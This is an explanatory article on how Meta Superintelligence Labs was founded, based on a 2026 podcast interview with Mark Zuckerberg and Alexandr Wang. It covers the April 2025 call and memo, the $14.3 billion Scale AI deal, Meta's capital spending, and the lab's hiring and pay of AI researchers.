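# How Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang say Meta Superintelligence Labs was founded

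## What did Zuckerberg and Wang say on the podcast?

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the AI division of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta announced it on 30 June 2025, when it put its AI research, model and product teams under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. In an interview of more than two hours on the podcast Cheeky Pint on 12 October 2026, Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, described how the lab began. They said Meta committed $100 billion or more to data centres and chips before it had seen the AI models that would have to justify the expense.

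### The speakers and the show

Wang was 29 when he gave the interview. He had dropped out of MIT and co-founded Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, and he ran it until June 2025. Meta then hired him in a deal worth $14 billion, according to the episode notes in Metacast's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. He stayed out of public view for most of the following year, so there are few accounts of the period in his own words.

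The host, John Collison, is co-founder and president of the payments company Stripe, which owns the show. The feed for Stripe's *Cheeky Pint* (2025) describes the show as interviews with "founders, builders, and leaders over a pint". A trailer came out on 16 June 2025. One of the first full episodes, with Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, followed two days later, according to dates in the podcast directory podm8. Meta's rivals also appear on the show. Sam Altman of OpenAI was the guest in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), seventeen days after Zuckerberg and Wang.

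Collison is a friendly interviewer. At an earlier Stripe event, available as Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he introduced Zuckerberg as a person who "has already invented the future more than once". His company also earns money from Muse, which they discuss in the interview. Muse is a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the US on 8 September 2026. It can shop for its users and pay with Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Muse can check out directly at more than a million businesses that accept Link, and Link issues a single-use virtual card for purchases elsewhere. Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe has taken a leading position in this new kind of payment. About twelve minutes of the interview are about shopping by AI.

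Meta released a new model, Muse Wonder, on the day the episode came out, so both guests were promoting a product. Zuckerberg had done the same five weeks earlier, when he gave Sources an interview on the day Muse launched, *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*.

### The story they told

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception, and Zuckerberg started asking for advice. According to Witman's account of the interview, *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), he phoned Wang, who followed up with a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Zuckerberg put Wang in charge and began rebuilding the team. At the end of 2025, Meta had no finished model but was preparing to spend what Zuckerberg remembers as "$100 billion, $200 billion", and Li warned Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Judging by the dates on Fortune's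 coverage, the lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in early April 2026. Muse Wonder followed in October.

This story takes up well under half of the conversation. In the chapter list for Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), "Betting $100B" runs about 19 minutes and the part on the lab itself runs 27. Much of the rest is about the product, how developers build models, and what might replace the smartphone.

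Zuckerberg also explained why a social media company should build its own models. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, to help Meta run itself better. He also thinks Meta's products need a particular mix of skills, above all a good understanding of images and video. Meta calls its larger aim personal superintelligence, meaning a very capable AI for each person that works towards that person's own goals. Zuckerberg had discussed this idea well before October 2026, along with his plans for capital spending, in The Information's *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook* (2025), two weeks after Meta announced the lab.

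### The terms

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best available when it is released. It can lose that label within months if better models come out.

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Zuckerberg's favourite example is his martial arts training. He put cameras in his gym, and Muse pulls still frames from the video, examines his balance and hip position, and coaches him between rounds. The agent took 30 seconds to respond, and breaks last only a minute, so he kept telling it to speed itself up. Muse writes the video-processing software itself, and Zuckerberg never sees the code. Wang's agent looks for obscure teas and buys them from farms in Taiwan and Japan.

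Training and running such models takes compute (computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres). In her 2025 interview with Cheeky Pint, Li described several demands on Meta's compute. The company's apps need it to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Training frontier models takes more, and if people like the resulting products, answering their requests takes still more.

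Companies state the size of a data centre in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the interview, Zuckerberg said a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs between $50 billion and $60 billion to build, plus about $15 billion a year to run, according to *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms* (Wallace, 2026). At that price, the cheque Zuckerberg remembers would pay for about two to four of them.

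Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as data centres and chips. It reduces profit gradually. Suppose a company pays $55 billion for a data centre and assumes that everything in it will last ten years. (In practice, buildings last much longer than chips.) Its accountants then subtract $5.5 billion from profit in each of those years, a charge called depreciation. But the company pays the cash during construction. Free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capex, reflects that spending immediately. Meta also subtracts principal payments on finance leases, which work much like loans to buy the asset.

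Profit and free cash flow can move very differently. Dina (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* that in the second quarter of 2026 Meta's profit fell by 14% and its free cash flow fell by 91%, to $784 million.

Li had a joke about this well before the lab existed. Zuckerberg once gave her a hat that said "EBITDA" (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a measure of profit that leaves out the cost of data centres. She decided Meta should wear "free cash flow" hats instead, and told Collison she hands them out "like candy".

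### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 gets a lukewarm reception. Zuckerberg calls Wang, who sends his memo two days later. | Witman |
| June 2025 | Wang leaves Scale AI for Meta. | Metacast |
| 18 June 2025 | Cheeky Pint releases its interview with Li. | podm8 |
| 30 June 2025 | Meta announces Meta Superintelligence Labs. | Witman |
| 15 July 2025 | The Information releases its interview with Zuckerberg on personal superintelligence. | The Information |
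| End of 2025 | Meta decides on the $100 billion-plus commitment. Li warns Wang at an executive gathering in Hawaii. | Cheeky Pint, Witman |
| Early April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark. | Fortune |
| July 2026 | Zuckerberg tells staff that the bets have not come to fruition. | Dina |
| 8 September 2026 | Meta launches the Muse app in the US. | Witman |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta releases Muse Wonder, and Cheeky Pint releases the interview. | Wallace |

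### How the press reported it

The producers opened the episode with Zuckerberg's remark about the cheque, the line most reporters would later use, and put "$100B AI" in the title.

Bloomberg led with the larger number. The Spanish version of its story, La República's *Zuckerberg admite que Meta no tenía certeza sobre su apuesta* (2026), refers to a $200 billion bet in its headline. A Chinese retelling of the Bloomberg report, 凤凰网's *扎克伯格承认豪赌AI没底* (2026), goes further and describes Meta as committing hundreds of billions. The Next Web, a technology news site, also changed the verb. The headline on Dina's article describes Meta as spending $200 billion, while the article says that Meta "committed" as much as $200 billion.

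Zuckerberg's words were looser than any of these. He said "like, I don't know, like $100 billion, $200 billion", which could be a range or a correction. Witman calls the figure "off the cuff", which seems right. Zuckerberg was also describing money that Meta was about to commit. Meta forecasts at most $145 billion of capital spending for all of 2026, so a commitment made at the end of 2025 could not have become $200 billion of capital spending by October. Dina points out that Meta has published no total for its commitments, so investors cannot check Zuckerberg's number against a filing.

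Fortune ran two articles. Witman's, on 17 October, opened with the call and the memo. Wallace's, three days later, was about Zuckerberg's wish to own his technology from the chips up. She suggests this wish may come from years of friction with Apple and Google over their smartphone platforms. She also quotes Wang's remark that committing so much money so early is "like the opposite of Lean Startup". *The Lean Startup* is a popular business book that advises founders to test a cheap version of a product before spending much on it.

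The Bloomberg report includes an admission that neither Fortune article has. According to 凤凰网's account of the report, Wang could not guarantee success and had only a gut judgement about where the team was heading. This wording has been translated into Chinese and back, and the site mistakenly gives Wang the name of the founder of the drone maker DJI. But Dina, who also relies on Bloomberg, reports much the same answer, that it was not at all clear the plan would work.

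While Wang explained Muse, Zuckerberg took a sip of Guinness and grimaced. The clip probably reached more people than anything said on the podcast. By 14 October it had nearly 7 million views on X, according to IrishCentral's *Mark Zuckerberg goes viral after sipping a pint of Guinness* (2026). Zuckerberg replied that this was just his face, as the Lithuanian outlet Lrytas reported in *Išvydę, kaip M. Zuckerbergas geria alų, internautai nesusilaikė* (2026).

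### How far to trust the account

Zuckerberg and Wang were recalling events from ten to eighteen months earlier, and how people judge those events affects both men's reputations. Zuckerberg estimated the length of the first call. Wang recounted Li's warning from memory; she had given it to him in private and was not there to correct him.

Both men regard Muse Wonder as a success, which probably makes them more cheerful when they describe the gamble. If the model had flopped, the same decision would look reckless. Only three months before the interview, Zuckerberg was telling his staff that the bets had not come to fruition.

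Zuckerberg's admission that he committed so much money without knowing whether the plan would work is more believable than the praise for the product. Telling shareholders this is awkward for a chief executive, particularly when they already worry about his spending, although a founder can also gain from seeming bold.

Some of the story has support from outside the interview. Fortune reported in June 2025, before anyone knew how the lab would turn out, that Zuckerberg and Wang had begun spending more time together that April. Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025, and the company expects $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026, an increase consistent with a very large decision around the turn of the year. Li had also expressed concern about building too much compute when she was interviewed on Cheeky Pint, months before the gathering in Hawaii. The interview's account of what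 the three said to one another in private relies only on Zuckerberg's and Wang's memories.

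## How did a phone call in April 2025 lead to a new laboratory?

Zuckerberg phoned Wang because Llama, Meta's family of large language models, was in trouble. Large language models are AI models that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write and program. Meta let anyone download and adapt Llama, while its main rivals only sold access to their best models. The 2023 and 2024 versions of Llama won over many developers. But Goldman and Garfinkle (2025), in *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet*, reported that Meta never stayed ahead for long, and that by the spring of 2025 Zuckerberg was growing frustrated.

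### Llama 4

Meta announced four Llama 4 models in April 2025 and released two of them, Scout and Maverick. Zuckerberg discussed them that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said Scout and Maverick were small or mid-sized models that offered a lot of intelligence for their cost. Meta would follow them with an even smaller model, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), and Behemoth. Behemoth had more than two trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3 model.

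Zuckerberg expected Behemoth to be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", and Meta advertised it as "one of the smartest LLMs in the world". But he told Patel that Meta was still working out how an ordinary developer could use something so big, and that it had needed new infrastructure just for the later stages of training. O'Brien (2025) noted in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* that Meta still had not released Behemoth in mid-June.

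Many people in the industry called Llama 4 a flop. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, listed complaints that the release seemed rushed, that Meta was not open enough about the models, and that its performance figures looked inflated. Meta also seemed to be falling behind DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also gives its models away. Falling behind DeepSeek probably hurt Meta more than losing to OpenAI, because Meta had led the market in free models.

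Part of the argument about performance figures concerned Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Patel told Zuckerberg that Maverick ranked only 35th there. Zuckerberg replied that such rankings are easy to game. He said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, but the version Meta released had no such tuning. He cared more about whether people liked using Meta's assistant.

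This is a reasonable criticism of the ranking. It also helps explain why people were suspicious, because developers could not download the version of Llama 4 that could top a leaderboard. Meta said that claims it had gamed the scores were "simply not true", and it blamed early bugs for mixed reports about the models' quality.

Bugs would not explain why Meta had fallen behind. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave a fuller explanation in July 2026, when Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed him for *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. An AI lab usually has some people improving the current model while others try out ideas for later ones. Bosworth said Meta had put everything into Llama 3, including the ideas it should have been saving, and had not noticed that it had none left for later models. So when Meta began building Llama 4, it was behind on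 reasoning and on "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a large model runs for each piece of text. According to Goldman and Garfinkle, 11 of the 14 original Llama authors had also left for competitors by June 2025.

Bosworth said the disappointment led Zuckerberg to see AI as the foundation of Meta rather than one of its many bets. Zuckerberg took personal charge of finding researchers and computing capacity, which Bosworth called going "founder mode".

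Zuckerberg publicly told Patel that he was "pretty happy with the first set of Llama 4 releases". Eighteen months later, on Cheeky Pint, he said Meta had been "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4", according to Witman. Both statements could be true, since he might have liked the two smaller models and still thought the programme was heading the wrong way. But he was asking for advice the same month he spoke to Patel, and chief executives rarely criticise a product they have just released, so he was probably more worried than he let Patel see.

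### The call and the memo

Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask if he had time for a call. "I was like, huh, interesting," Wang recalled. They already knew each other. Meta had been a customer of Scale AI since 2019 and had bought shares in it in 2024. Wang had also occasionally asked Zuckerberg for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang reveals Mark Zuckerberg’s interesting WhatsApp habit* (2026).

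Zuckerberg thinks the call lasted about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo explaining what he would do in Zuckerberg's place.

Zuckerberg remembers two principles from the memo. The first was talent density, the share of exceptional people in a team. He recalls Wang advising that "you don't need a lot of people" as long as they are good enough.

Wang gave a reason for this view in an October 2026 interview with David Senra, who hosts a podcast about company founders. He compared AI research to digging for diamonds and contrasted it with building a skyscraper, according to a Chinese translation of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026). A construction company that doubles its workforce can expect to build faster, but in research a few discoveries produce most of the progress, so adding average people may achieve very little.

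The second principle was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was prepared to rebuild the team, which meant he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave other labs. Wang was not a researcher and had never built a leading language model. But a former Scale manager told Goldman and Garfinkle that he was "a great recruiter", and he knew an unusually large number of people. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and once Wang's roommate, had jokingly told him to tone down the networking. The job Wang described in his memo therefore suited him better than it would have suited most scientists.

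Wang also told Senra that, before the Scale deal, he had given Zuckerberg an argument for why Meta in particular should take superintelligence seriously, so it may have come up in the call or the memo. If AI could do nearly everything people can, he said, it would take over the tasks they have to do and leave them more time for what they want to do. People already used Meta's apps for things they wanted to do, such as following their friends and hobbies, so Meta would be in an unusual position to benefit. Some of this later went into Meta's idea of personal superintelligence.

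It is hard to know how much of this was new to Zuckerberg. Technology executives often talk about talent density, and when Collison interviewed him at Stripe's event in the spring of 2025, Zuckerberg predicted that AI would let companies rely on a "core talent-dense team" and hand over much of their other work. He may have picked up the phrase from Wang, or he may have liked the memo because he already half agreed with it. He may also remember its advice better because he has since rebuilt Meta's AI team along those lines.

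### What Scale AI did

Wang and Lucy Guo, a product designer, founded Scale in 2016, when Wang was a 19-year-old student. The company hired people to label data. For example, they drew boxes around the pedestrians in street photographs. A self-driving car's software needs many thousands of these labelled photographs to learn what a pedestrian looks like. Scale's customers included General Motors and Toyota.

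Language models created a new kind of work. A model trained only on text from the internet can continue a sentence, but it follows instructions poorly. One remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several of the model's answers and say which they prefer, and developers use those judgements to train the model to give similar answers. Scale worked with OpenAI on some of the earliest such experiments in 2019.

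By 2025 Scale was selling data to most of the large AI developers. It also tested finished models for weaknesses, and advertised that service on the episode of Patel's podcast in which Zuckerberg defended Llama 4. A lawyer suing Scale over its treatment of workers estimated that it used about 60,000 contractors.

Scale's success depended on staying neutral. Anyone who sees which tasks a lab sends out for labelling can guess what the lab is trying to teach its next model, so customers had to trust that Scale would not favour one over another. In 2024 Wang told Fortune that his company was not developing a leading language model and served "the entire ecosystem".

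### The negotiations

Zuckerberg soon wanted to hire Wang as well as consult him. He invited Wang to his houses in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, and came to trust his opinion. Wang resisted when Zuckerberg first proposed that he join Meta. A person familiar with the negotiations told Goldman and Garfinkle that Wang would leave Scale only if its investors made a worthwhile profit immediately. The company depended heavily on Wang, its founder, so their shares might have lost much of their value if he had simply taken a job elsewhere.

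The two men negotiated on and off throughout May. The first proposal was for Meta to invest $5 billion. On 12 June 2025 Scale announced that Meta would invest $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. That price valued Scale at about $29.2 billion, about 17% more than the $25 billion valuation at which it had recently offered employees and investors a chance to sell shares.

Wang told Senra that the deal took five or six weeks, which, counting back from 12 June, puts its start at 1 May at the earliest. If the first call took place in April, either it came at the very end of the month and Wang was rounding down, or he was counting from the start of serious talks. The second explanation fits better with the reports of negotiations in May. In either case, he agreed within about two months of the message to leave a company he had run for most of his adult life.

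Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, though Meta might be able to convert them later. The contract also gave Wang a reason to stay at Meta. If he left, each of Meta's shares would convert into 1.5 shares, which would reduce the percentage of Scale that every other shareholder owned, including Wang. For example, if Scale had 100 shares and Meta owned 49, Meta would own 73.5 of 124.5 shares after the conversion, or about 59%.

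Meta also agreed to buy at least $500 million of data from Scale every year for five years. The purchases and the investment together came to at least $16.8 billion. Wang's cash and equity in the deal were worth more than $5 billion, according to Bloomberg. Guo, who had left Scale in 2018, received $750 million.

### Why Meta bought only 49%

Technology companies had been making deals of this kind for over a year. Microsoft hired the chief executive of the AI start-up Inflection and some of his key staff without buying the company. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. In each case the large company got the people it wanted, and often a licence to use the start-up's technology.

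The main advantage is legal. Competition authorities can investigate an acquisition and try to block it, but according to Goldman, they find this harder when the buyer has not formally acquired the company. The structure also suited Zuckerberg because he was in a hurry, and a regulator's review can last many months. And it let Scale keep calling itself independent, which it had to do to keep selling to Meta's competitors.

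Nusca (2025), in *Meta invests $14.3 billion in Scale AI, hires CEO Alexandr Wang*, called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", meaning the purchase of a company mainly to get its staff. Some observers instead thought Meta wanted to secure an important source of training data and keep it from everyone else. Ryan Kolln, who runs the competing data company Appen, doubted this because AI developers benefit from using several suppliers with different specialities, so relying on one would be a risk.

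The terms mostly support the acqui-hire explanation. Meta accepted shares without votes, which would be a strange choice if it wanted to control a supplier, and it demanded compensation if one particular person left. The promise to spend $500 million a year suggests Meta also wanted the data, but it was already Scale's customer and could have ordered more without buying half the company.

### Scale after the deal

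Wang announced his departure quickly, and perhaps badly. When he addressed the staff at Scale's San Francisco office the day after the news, many of them thought he had already left, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). They applauded him, and he cried. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board, so he helped oversee the company while working for Meta, one of its customers.

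Even before the announcement, Scale expected two of its other customers, Google and OpenAI, to leave, according to a person who spoke to Platformer for *Meta looks for an AI reset*. They would not want Meta to learn how they were using Scale's services. Soon after the announcement, news reports said that both were planning to leave. Droege published a post promising that Scale would stay independent and would not favour any company's models, though Meta still owned 49% of it.

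Palazzolo reported in *What Meta Gains From Scale CEO Alex Wang* that Scale's investors were also unsure about its future, even though the deal was designed to satisfy them. Global Finance's *How Scale AI Founder Wang Won Meta’s AI Crown* reports that Scale laid off 14% of its workforce, about 200 full-time employees, shortly after Wang's appointment. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the layoffs were connected to the lost business.

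Meta therefore paid a high price for part of Scale, even though the deal was likely to drive away Scale's customers. The investment makes little sense as a purchase of Scale's future profits. But if Zuckerberg thought Wang could rescue Meta, a business with annual revenue of more than $164 billion, he may not have cared much what happened to the Scale shares.

### Was it really one call?

Fortune introduced Witman's article by saying the podcast revealed "how one phone call became Meta Superintelligence Labs". Reports from 2025 support the start of that story. A person familiar with the negotiations told Goldman and Garfinkle that Zuckerberg approached Wang in April and said he wanted to work more closely with him.

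But the same reporting describes a relationship that developed over many conversations. Wang visited Zuckerberg's houses, and Zuckerberg sometimes cited Wang's views to his other advisers. Huang, in *Why Meta is Betting Nearly $15 Billion on Alexandr Wang*, reported at the time of the deal that Zuckerberg had "increasingly sought the counsel" of Wang over the previous few months. The accounts also differ slightly on what Zuckerberg wanted. In the podcast version he was looking for advice, while in the 2025 source he proposed working more closely from the start. He may have been considering Wang for a job before he sent the message.

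Zuckerberg was also talking to other companies. News reports in June 2025 said Meta had recently held talks about buying Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Meta tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Meta founds Superintelligence Labs with top acquisitions from OpenAI and Google*. Meta then hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross. One of Goldman and Garfinkle's sources said Meta was also negotiating to buy the venture capital fund that Gross ran with Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the programming site GitHub.

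Many of these talks seem to have happened during the negotiations with Scale. Nobody has published a full chronology, so it is unclear whether Zuckerberg approached the others before or after he read Wang's memo. If he approached them afterwards, he may have been following its advice to find exceptional people. Otherwise, Wang was one of several candidates for solving a problem that Zuckerberg had already decided to spend heavily on.

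The call settled little. Wang could have kept saying no, or Zuckerberg could have refused to go above $5 billion. If Sutskever had agreed to sell, Meta would have gained one of the best-known researchers in the field, and Wang might have been offered a smaller role. Meta would probably have set up some sort of new laboratory in 2025 even if Wang had ignored the message, but the call helps explain why he ended up running it.

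### The memo of 30 June

Wang's job grew quickly. When news of his move broke, he was going to lead a new superintelligence team of about 50 people, according to some reports. On 30 June 2025, eighteen days after the Scale announcement, Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of all Meta's AI work in a memo to staff, which Goldman (2025) obtained for *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*.

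Zuckerberg wrote that the new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, would contain "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams". The foundations team developed Llama, and the product teams built Meta's assistant and other AI features. FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research, was Meta's research group, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun had founded in 2013. The organisation also included a new lab, the fresh start Wang had recommended, which Zuckerberg created to develop the next generation of models.

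Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. Zuckerberg called him "the most impressive founder of his generation" and said they had worked together for several years. Before the announcement, a researcher at Meta answered "Nope" when Goldman and Garfinkle asked whether the company's scientists would accept Wang as their leader.

Friedman joined to lead the division with Wang and took charge of AI products and applied research. He had spent the previous year in a group of outside advisers to Meta, which Zuckerberg wrote had given him a good sense of the company's plans. He knew Wang as a long-standing investor in Scale, and in 2023 the two had hosted a private conference in Utah on AI and national security. The day after it ended, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and within 48 hours both men were approached about running OpenAI temporarily, but they declined.

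The memo also named 11 researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he wanted to give everyone a personal version of it. Wang told Senra that he, Friedman and others had helped Zuckerberg write a memo on personal superintelligence that summer, which may have been this one.

Wang had controlled every detail at Scale until decisions piled up waiting for him. He told Senra that he could not work that way at Meta because he was neither an AI researcher nor a product designer. According to 凤凰网's *Scale AI创始人汪滔谈创业管理* (2026), he decided to concentrate on recruiting AI researchers and product designers.

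## Did a small, highly paid team replace Meta's old AI organisation?

Wang was recruiting for a lab that Zuckerberg wanted to keep small. In an interview for Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Zuckerberg said Meta had not been on course to reach the frontier, so he "decided that we should take a step back and build a new lab". He said the new lab had a "real focus on talent density". Cheeky Pint's episode notes call this a "complete talent reboot".

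The new team took over Meta's most advanced models. But it was always part of a much larger organisation, and in 2026 Meta assigned thousands more people to support it.

### The argument for talent density

Wang compared research to digging for diamonds because ideas so rarely work. He told Senra that a researcher may try 100 ideas and find that 99 lead nowhere, but the one that works can justify all the others. According to TMTPost's *汪滔交底*, an account of the interview, he contrasted this with Scale's data business, which could improve a process by 1% one day and 2% the next.

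The cost of compute strengthens the argument. Researchers often have to train a model to test an idea, and even a rich lab can afford only a limited number of large experiments. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a lab can pay for 1,000 a year. If one idea in 100 works, the lab will make ten discoveries. Hiring more people of the same ability won't help, because they would share the same 1,000 experiments. But if the lab hires people whose ideas work one time in 25, it will make 40 discoveries with the same chips. The first team would need four times as much compute to match that.

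This is why very high pay might make sense for Meta. Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that the cost of the best researchers "is actually still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres. Fifty researchers with packages of $100 million each would cost $5 billion, or about 3% of the most that Meta expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. Companies usually spread such packages over several years, so the annual share would be smaller.

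Zuckerberg also implied that Meta could offer more compute per researcher than labs such as OpenAI, which sometimes ran short of chips. He said the researchers he was recruiting wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible, whereas ambitious managers normally ask how many people they will be in charge of.

Small teams also spend less time coordinating. A team of 50 contains 1,225 pairs of people, and a team of 500 contains 124,750. Most of those pairs never need to talk, but a large organisation has to employ managers and hold meetings to make sure the right ones do.

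For products, Wang's argument is about taste. He told Senra that large companies often produce Frankenstein's monsters because every product manager wants to add something, and that users can tell nobody was in charge of the whole. So Meta's leaders kept other departments from crowding into the Muse project, even though they knew it might be the company's most important product of the year, according to 虎嗅网. Wang said that if any one person's ideas shaped the design, they were Friedman's.

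A 2011 study in *Organization Science*, cited by Fortune (2025), found that Wall Street research teams did slightly worse once they had too many high performers. The finding may not apply to AI researchers, but 50 people who were each the best in their last team could easily disagree about whose idea should get the chips.

### Wang's evidence

Wang's main evidence is Muse. He said fewer than 200 people worked on the model and the product combined. A team built the first prototype in one or two weeks in February 2026 and spent the next seven months making it reliable.

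That is fast for a company of Meta's size, but it is only one product, and Meta did not have a team of 2,000 people build another version for comparison. The new team also had much more money and compute than the people who made Llama 4, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from talent.

In Wang's account, those seven months also sound like patient, incremental work, which he called unglamorous. The team kept a table of more than 100 things that a good personal agent had to do, with a test and a minimum standard for each. Many versions of the model passed about 80 of the tests and failed about 20, and the team kept training until a version passed them all. A small team may still have done this better than a large one would have, but the reason would be focus rather than a few brilliant discoveries.

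### Who came in the summer of 2025

On the day Meta announced the lab, the AI researcher Will Brown explained the hiring on the technology show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's *Will Brown breaks down Meta's AI talent raid* (2025), Meta wanted about 20 senior researchers who had taken models from first experiments to release. Meta already had many distinguished scientists in FAIR, but FAIR did foundational research without product deadlines.

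Seven of the 11 recruits in Zuckerberg's memo came from OpenAI. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT, and Zuckerberg made him the lab's chief scientist in July 2025. The lab clearly needed one, since Wang could not direct the science himself.

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting in person. The episode notes on Metacast for Wang's May 2026 interview with the podcast Core Memory mention Zuckerberg delivering soup to recruits. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has said that Zuckerberg took soup to a member of Chen's staff, and that Chen then started taking soup to people he wanted to hire from Meta.

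Meta was still hiring from rivals a year later. In August 2026 it recruited Luke Metz, a co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

### What they were paid

None of the researchers has published a contract, so the figures come from journalists' sources and from competitors. The best-known figure came from Altman, who said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, said the three had not received such bonuses.

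They may have been talking about different things. A company pays a signing bonus when someone joins, while a package can include salary and shares earned over several years. The following month, The Information treated $100 million packages as established fact. It is plausible that a few people were offered packages of that size, but there is little evidence for $100 million signing bonuses, and Altman had a reason to make Meta look desperate.

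Some reported offers were larger. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years after Zuckerberg doubled an earlier offer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, turned down a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. That total would have depended on bonuses and a large rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, and nobody has published the terms he accepted.

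By the end of August 2025, two recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month each at Meta. They were a small share of the new team, but their return shows that Meta could not keep everyone with money.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI tried to keep its staff by paying them more. Chen told colleagues in June 2025 that he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that OpenAI was reconsidering its pay.

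Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, refused to match Meta's offers to individual employees. He said it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had happened to pick that person. This is also an objection to the argument for talent density, which works only if Meta can tell who the exceptional people are. If it often picks people who are merely well known, it pays far more for much the same work.

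Altman told OpenAI's staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", meaning that people who believe in a lab's purpose will do better than those who join for the pay. Wang answered this kind of criticism in his Core Memory interview. He called it "unfair" to claim that Meta's researchers were there only for the money, according to a Business Insider headline listed in *Alexandr Wang's First Meta Interview*, an AI-generated summary of the interview.

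He is probably right that the researchers didn't join only for the money. Most of them already had well-paid jobs at labs with better models than Meta's, and Meta was also offering them unusual amounts of compute and a chance to start again. But Meta would probably not have offered so much money if the mission had been enough to persuade them. How many of them stay after they have earned their shares will be better evidence of their motives than anything Wang or Altman can say.

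### From a new lab to a division of thousands

Even in MSL's first summer, the small team was one part of a large division. In August 2025 Meta reorganised its AI staff again and divided MSL into four groups. TBD Lab (short for "to be determined") contained most of the new recruits and built the large models. FAIR continued its long-term research, Friedman ran products and applied research, and the fourth group handled infrastructure. Fortune (2025) described Wang at this point as overseeing a "sprawling operation" of thousands of engineers and scientists.

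In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the other three groups but spared TBD Lab and kept hiring for it. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, and that each person would have more responsibility. The cuts removed roughly one job in six and left MSL with just under 3,000 people, still far more than the number of new recruits.

LeCun, FAIR's founder and Meta's chief AI scientist, announced the following month that he was leaving to start a company. He had argued for years that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence by themselves. He wanted to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. Meta was putting nearly everything into large language models, and it had made him report to Wang, who was less than half his age.

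After leaving Meta, LeCun said that Wang was inexperienced. The podcast The Artificial Intelligence Show discussed the remark in January 2026, and a summary on StationLM specifies that he meant inexperience in leading research. LeCun was not neutral, since he had lost influence to Wang and was building a rival company. But *Alexandr Wang谈创业管理* (杨, 2026) reports that Wang agrees he is not an AI researcher. Wang and LeCun disagree about whether a good recruiter can run the lab anyway. Wang's plan depends on recognising the best researchers, which may be difficult for a leader with little research experience. Zhao and the other senior recruits could help him do this.

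### Two hundred direct reports

In October 2026 Wang told Senra that more than 200 people report directly to him. In principle, every researcher in TBD Lab does.

The researchers work in small groups called pods, each with a technical lead who makes the important decisions about its work, according to TMTPost. Wang says he wanted to remove layers of management but keep technical coordination. He argues that if Meta has paid so much for the best researchers, it should trust them to work without daily supervision. He compares his own role to that of a coach, who sets the direction and finds people and resources.

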